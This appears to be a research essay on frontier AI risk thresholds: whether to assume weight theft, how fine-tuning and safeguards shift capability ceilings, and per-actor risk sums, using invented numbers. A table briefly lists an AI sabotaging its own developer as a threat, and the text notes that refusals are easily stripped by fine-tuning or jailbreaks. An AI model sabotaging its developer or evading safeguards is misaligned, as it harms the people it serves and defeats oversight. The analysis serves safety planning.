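Evaluators should use absolute risk to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because a threshold based on marginal risk would rise with every careless release. Marginal risk is relevant when a developer is deciding whether withholding or delaying the model would make anyone safer.

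### The reference actor for each harm

| Harm | Reference actor | Role of weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Novices make known chemical or biological weapons | A novice with a jailbreak, or with a copy that someone else has stripped of refusals | Matters if the thief publishes the weights or sells access |
| A funded team develops a new weapon | Several trained scientists with millions of dollars and a bought or stolen copy | An important route, because the team needs reliable help for months |
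| Major cyberattacks | An experienced criminal group or a state agency | Matters for attacks beyond the reach of free models |
| An AI sabotages its own developer | The model itself, with the access its developer has given it | None needed |
| An employee misuses an automated research staff | An insider with the highest level of access | None needed, because the insider can use the company's computers |
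| A rival automates its own AI research | A state, or a company it protects, with many chips and its own AI developers | The main route, limited by computing power and know-how |

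## How far the assumption lowers the usable ceiling

Refusals are easy to remove, fine-tuning usually adds a modest amount of capability, and the chance of theft depends greatly on who the thief is and how good the developer's security is. These findings determine how much capability a developer gives up by assuming that an attacker has stolen the model, and whether the models it can still use are good enough for alignment research.

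### The ceiling as a subtraction

Let H be the level at which a model with good prompts and tools, but no safeguards, becomes able to contribute to a catastrophe. A model somewhat below H can still become dangerous if a thief trains it further. Let f be the capability that fine-tuning adds, and m a margin for improvements that people discover later. Then:

ceiling assuming a thief = H − f − m

A developer that trusts its safeguards can go beyond H, because its customers can't get at everything the model knows. Let s be the extra capability that the safeguards make acceptable. Then:

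ceiling with trusted safeguards = H + s − m

If the margin is the same in both cases, assuming that an attacker has stolen the model lowers the usable ceiling by s + f. The ceiling therefore drops most for developers with the best safeguards. A developer whose filters hardly work has a small s, so ignoring those filters lowers the ceiling only a little.

In both formulas, the danger begins at a single capability level, H. Actual risk rises gradually with capability, but the subtraction is useful for seeing which quantities matter.

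### What new techniques have added in the past

The margin m is hard to choose because it covers techniques that don't exist yet. Past techniques are the best guide. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews fourteen ways of improving a finished model. It expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same result. If giving a model a new tool improves it as much as training it with five times the computing power would have, the gain is 5.

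Researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power to train.

| Technique | Tested on | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools | Facts and arithmetic | More than 20 | 0.1% |
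| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Answering questions | More than 13 | 0.01% |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | Maths problems | More than 26 | 0.05% |
| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles the model wrote itself | Programming | More than 22 | 0.04% |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | A broad range of tasks | About 10 | 2.5% |

Most of the gains were above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Anthropic's old 1 per cent budget would have covered most of these techniques.

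Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure, partly because the inventors of a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does best. Many gains were also narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on that task but none on many other language tests. The team expected diminishing returns from combining techniques but had too little data to measure them, so the total possible improvement to a finished model remained unknown.

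These figures mostly no longer apply, because developers now build tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models before release, and a thief would gain nothing by adding them again. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, arrived only in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates its compute-equivalent gain at roughly 10, with individual estimates between 1 and 100. About half the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer, which uses more compute for each answer.

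Epoch stresses its estimate is highly uncertain. It found almost no improvement on about a tenth of the tests, and the largest gains in subjects such as maths and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer. If future techniques follow the same pattern, developers need a larger margin for hacking, where it is easy to check whether an exploit works, than for biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

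### A year of progress in an invented example

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

Suppose that a model without safeguards becomes dangerous at 160 on this index. Safeguards raise that level by 10 points, fine-tuning adds 4 points to the model's capability, and the developer keeps a margin of 3 points whether or not it assumes theft. If the developer trusts its safeguards, the ceiling is 160 + 10 − 3 = 167. If it assumes a thief will fine-tune the model, the ceiling is 160 − 4 − 3 = 153. The assumption lowers the ceiling by 14 points, or about a year of progress, since Epoch's trend line passes 153 in October 2025 and 167 in October 2026.

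The developer would reach its ceiling a year earlier and would have to stay there until someone found better protections. If AI progress were twice as fast, 14 points would take only six months, but the developer would still give up as much capability.

A margin of 3 points is small by past standards. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold difference in training compute. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic illustrates an ordinary year of progress with a ninefold increase in computing power and efficiency combined. If that ninefold increase corresponds to 14 points on the index, a sixfold buffer equals about 11 points.

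Reasoning training would have used up even that. Epoch treats OpenAI's o1 as GPT-4o with added reasoning training, and estimates that this training probably took less than 20 per cent more computing power. On the index, o1 scored 13 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Few thieves could have developed the technique themselves, but anyone with a stolen copy could have tried it once others had worked out how.

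Arguably, the margin should also be larger for a thief than for a customer. Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer needs a smaller margin if it monitors how customers use its model and can cut off dangerous use. It can't do that with a stolen copy. If the developer kept its margin of 3 for customers but used 13 for a thief, the thief's ceiling would fall to 143, and the assumption would lower the usable ceiling by 24 points, or about 21 months of progress.

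### Inputs nobody has measured

None of the four quantities has a reliable value on a general index. H is especially doubtful, because two models with the same overall score can differ greatly in virology or hacking. A developer would need a separate H for each kind of harm and would have to measure it with tests that stop well short of making a weapon.

There appears to be no published estimate of s, although a trial could produce one. In 2023, Anthropic suggested comparing how well groups of people with the skills of real attackers did with and without access to a model. Researchers could instead give one group a strong model with safeguards and other groups a series of weaker models without them. If the strong model helped its group only as much as an unsafeguarded model 10 points lower on the index, the safeguards would be worth about 10 points. The result might not last, since one new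 universal jailbreak could reduce s almost to zero.

OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous gives a rough idea of f. The original model scored 141 on the index and o3 scored 147. After the malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's biology tests, so the treatment, including a browser and the removal of refusals, might have added 6 points. But after training away both models' refusals, OpenAI also found gpt-oss about equal in biology to o4-mini, which scored 146. If gpt-oss was already that good at biology, the specialised training added very little there. It also added almost nothing in cybersecurity.

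The index is too imprecise to establish how far the assumption lowers the ceiling. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for a leading model in 2026 typically spans about 6 points, more than the 4 points that fine-tuning adds in the example. The 14-point figure therefore only illustrates the calculation, and a real developer might find that the assumption lowers its ceiling by 5 points or by 30.

### Adding up the risk from each actor

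The subtraction treats theft as certain. A developer could instead estimate the risk from each actor and add the results:

total risk = sum over actors of (chance of access × chance of a catastrophe given access)

Here is an invented case for one model over its useful life. Customers certainly have access, but safeguards keep their chance of causing a catastrophe low. A criminal thief is less likely than a state to get the model, but would be more likely to use it recklessly or sell it to someone who would.

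| Actor | Chance of catastrophe given access | Chance of access, strong security | Risk | Chance of access, weak security | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Criminal thief | 5% | 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.4 | 2.0% |
| State thief | 1% | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Total | | | 0.4% | | 2.9% |

An evaluator who assumed that a criminal had certainly stolen the model would put the risk at 5 per cent in both cases. That overstates the total risk by a factor of 12.5 with strong security, but only 1.7 with weak security. The assumption is therefore a fair approximation for a poorly protected developer, but it leaves out most of the reduction in risk that a well-protected developer has achieved.

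If society accepts a total risk of 1 per cent, only the developer with strong security can use the model, not the one with weak security. An evaluator who assumes that theft is certain would stop both. That rule gives a developer no reason to spend money on security, because it could never get permission to use a better model by doing so.

We can convert these risks back into capability levels if we know how fast risk grows with capability. Suppose every actor's chance of causing a catastrophe doubles with each 5 points on the index, and the limit is still 1 per cent.

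| What the evaluator counts | Risk from this model | Ceiling compared with this model |
|---|---|---|
| Customers only | 0.1% | 16.6 points higher |
| All actors, strong security | 0.4% | 6.6 points higher |
| All actors, weak security | 2.9% | 7.7 points lower |
| A criminal thief, with theft certain | 5% | 11.6 points lower |

Assuming that theft is certain now lowers the usable ceiling by about 18 points for the well-protected developer, or 16 months of progress at the recent rate. For the poorly protected developer, it lowers the ceiling by only 4 points, or a little over three months. Ignoring theft is also a serious mistake, because it would set the ceiling 10 points too high for the first developer and 24 points too high for the second.

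The sum is only as reliable as the estimates in it, and the chance of a catastrophe given access is at least as uncertain as the chance of theft. It also leaves out people who get the model from a thief, unless the evaluator counts them in the thief's figure. Still, two experts who disagree about the total can compare their tables to see where they differ. They might find that they agree about criminals and disagree only about states.

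### Separate thresholds for holding and offering a model

A developer can also stop using one threshold for both theft and deployment. Anthropic's 2023 policy separated "containment risks", which come from merely possessing a powerful model, from "deployment risks", which come from using it. It treated theft as a containment risk. A developer had to secure the weights well enough before it trained a dangerous model, and had to show that the safeguards worked before anyone used the model.

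This lets evaluators assume the attacker is a thief when they set the security requirement and a customer when they test the filters. In the invented case, thieves account for 0.3 percentage points of the risk with strong security and 2.8 with weak security. Better filters can't reduce either figure, so if a developer with weak security spent another year improving its refusals, the total risk would still be at least 2.8 per cent.

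The threshold for holding a model matters first, because a developer can't use a model it isn't allowed to keep. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model turned out to have passed the next safety level during training, before the required security was ready, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights. Senior staff would then decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

Google makes a similar division in its 2026 framework. When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, Google requires misuse safeguards only for external deployment. It can keep developing the model and using it internally without them if it has secured the weights adequately. For a model that reaches a critical level in machine-learning research, Google also requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses, since such a model could cause serious harm without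 leaving the company.

For alignment research, this is a considerable advantage over a single threshold. A model with dangerous knowledge of virology could still help Google's own safety researchers, who would have no reason to ask it about viruses. Google would have to protect the weights from theft, but it wouldn't have to prove that its filters could withstand millions of customers.

### Thresholds that depend on security

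If better security makes a more capable model acceptable, a developer can publish in advance how much security each level of capability requires. In its second framework, Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, recommended a minimum security level for each critical capability level, with particularly high minimums for machine-learning research. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, the September 2025 version called for Security Level 4, the highest in the framework, for a model able to fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities.

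Anthropic's 2026 recommendations follow the same pattern, moving from precautions against opportunistic theft to security around RAND's SL4. In effect, each step up in security removes the weakest remaining class of thief from the calculation, and the usable ceiling rises until the next class becomes the main concern.

Such a schedule rewards developers for improving their security, but it depends on an honest assessment of that security. A developer that wrongly claims SL4 gets the higher ceiling without having reduced the risk. Moving up a step also takes a long time. If a security measure takes two years to build and the best models gain 14 points a year, a developer has to start work when its models are 28 points below the level that requires the measure.

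Google and Anthropic have also left themselves ways around their schedules, so the ceiling doesn't strictly bind them. Google can judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risks. If every developer did this, they could all hold dangerous models with equally poor protection. At its threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic commits only to pursue the goals in its safety roadmap, and Williams and Freund point out that it doesn't treat those goals as hard commitments.

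### The thief as a stand-in for future elicitation

Some evaluators have a reason to assume that an attacker has stolen the model even if they think theft is very unlikely, because failing to find an ability in a test doesn't prove that the model lacks it. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, commits the company to account for this uncertainty in its assessments.

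One way to compensate is to fine-tune the model, as a thief could, before testing it. If it still can't do the dangerous task, later users will probably fail too, since fine-tuning usually matched or beat the best jailbreaks in Che and colleagues' experiments.

Fine-tuning, however, differs from future elicitation. Fine-tuning a model on virology in 2023 would have revealed little about how much reasoning training would improve its mathematics a year later. An evaluator who assumes a thief in order to account for future elicitation may therefore allow too much for it in one field and too little in another. If the fine-tuned test already covers most of what later users could achieve, also subtracting the full margin m would count the same improvement twice and set the ceiling too low.

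A margin often works better if it covers only a limited period. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Suppose such improvements add 4 points a year. A model that the developer retests every three months, and can withdraw, then needs a margin of about 1 point, while a stolen copy that stays ahead of free models for nine months needs about 3. The evaluator can use the first margin for customers and the second for thieves, weighting the thieves by their chance of success.

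The stand-in is least useful for AI research. Google expects no outsider to try much harder at this than it does, so it can partly judge its models by how much they speed up its own work. An outside thief would add little, and f would be close to zero. But H would be easier to miss, because a developer might not notice how far its research had accelerated until the model was well past the threshold.

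### When the ceiling falls below the usefulness floor

No one appears to have published a measurement of the usefulness floor, the lowest capability at which a model appreciably speeds up alignment research. The floor probably differs by task. Anthropic plans to have AI search its development logs for training data or methods that conflict with the principles it has published for its models. A fairly modest model might do that well, but a model that chose its own research questions would have to be much more capable.

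Suppose that checking logs takes a score of 150 on the index, running experiments to a researcher's plan takes 160, and devising new lines of research takes 170. With the ceilings from the first example, the assumption makes a difference to only one of the three:

| Alignment task | Floor | Ceiling of 167, trusted safeguards | Ceiling of 153, assuming a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking development logs | 150 | Available | Available |
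| Running planned experiments | 160 | Available | Ruled out |
| Devising new research | 170 | Ruled out | Ruled out |

A developer in this position could improve its security, restrict access, or keep the model for internal use. These options have very different effects on the total risk. The next table uses the invented customers and thieves again, with the added assumption that keeping the model internal would also halve the chance of theft, because fewer computers would hold a copy.

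| How the developer uses the model | Risk with strong security | Risk with weak security |
|---|---|---|
| Sells it to customers | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Internal use only, theft equally likely | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| Internal use only, theft half as likely | 0.15% | 1.4% |

With weak security, even the most favourable kind of internal use exceeds the 1 per cent limit. Restricting access mainly removes the risk from customers, which was already small. Internal use also adds two risks that the table leaves out, one from a malicious employee and one from the model itself. It also lengthens the time that a thief would have something nobody else can get.

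Moving from weak to strong security raises the ceiling far more, by about 14 points at the assumed rate of one doubling for every 5 points. That would allow all the work between the two ceilings in the first example. Even a small improvement can be worth a delay. Six weeks of progress at the recent rate is about 1.6 points, so by this measure a six-week delay would be worthwhile if it permanently reduced the total risk by a fifth.

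Restricted access has other advantages for alignment research. A developer could let vetted outside researchers use a model that it wouldn't sell to the public. If it limited the model to its own staff, independent researchers couldn't check the company's conclusions about its own systems.

Developers have more options when the danger comes from a subject that alignment research doesn't require. Running experiments on another AI doesn't require knowing how to grow a virus, so filtering biology out of a model's training data can raise H for biological weapons without making the model less useful for alignment research.

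That approach fails for automated AI research, because alignment research is largely the same work. A model that can design an experiment, write the training code and interpret the results can do so for a rival trying to build more powerful AI. As models become more useful to alignment researchers, they become more valuable to a state that might steal them. Anthropic expects that once models can automate AI research, they might also do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments. The company would then be relying on AI for safety work at the same capability level where it recommends security against the most powerful states.

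A fixed limit on risk also leaves out the research's possible benefits. Suppose alignment work done with the model would reduce the chance of a later catastrophe by 1 percentage point. With strong security, using the model adds 0.4 points of risk, so people are safer if the developer goes ahead. With weak security, it adds 2.9 points, so people are safer if the developer waits. An evaluator who assumed theft was certain would count 5 points of added risk in both cases and reject both, giving up a net risk reduction of 0.6 points in the strong-security case.

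The estimate of a model's benefit is open to abuse because it would usually come from the company that wants to use the model. Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it aims to have outside reviewers examine those reports. For a model meant to speed up alignment research, the reviewers would need evidence of how much the research had gained from earlier models and how well the developer had protected the weights.
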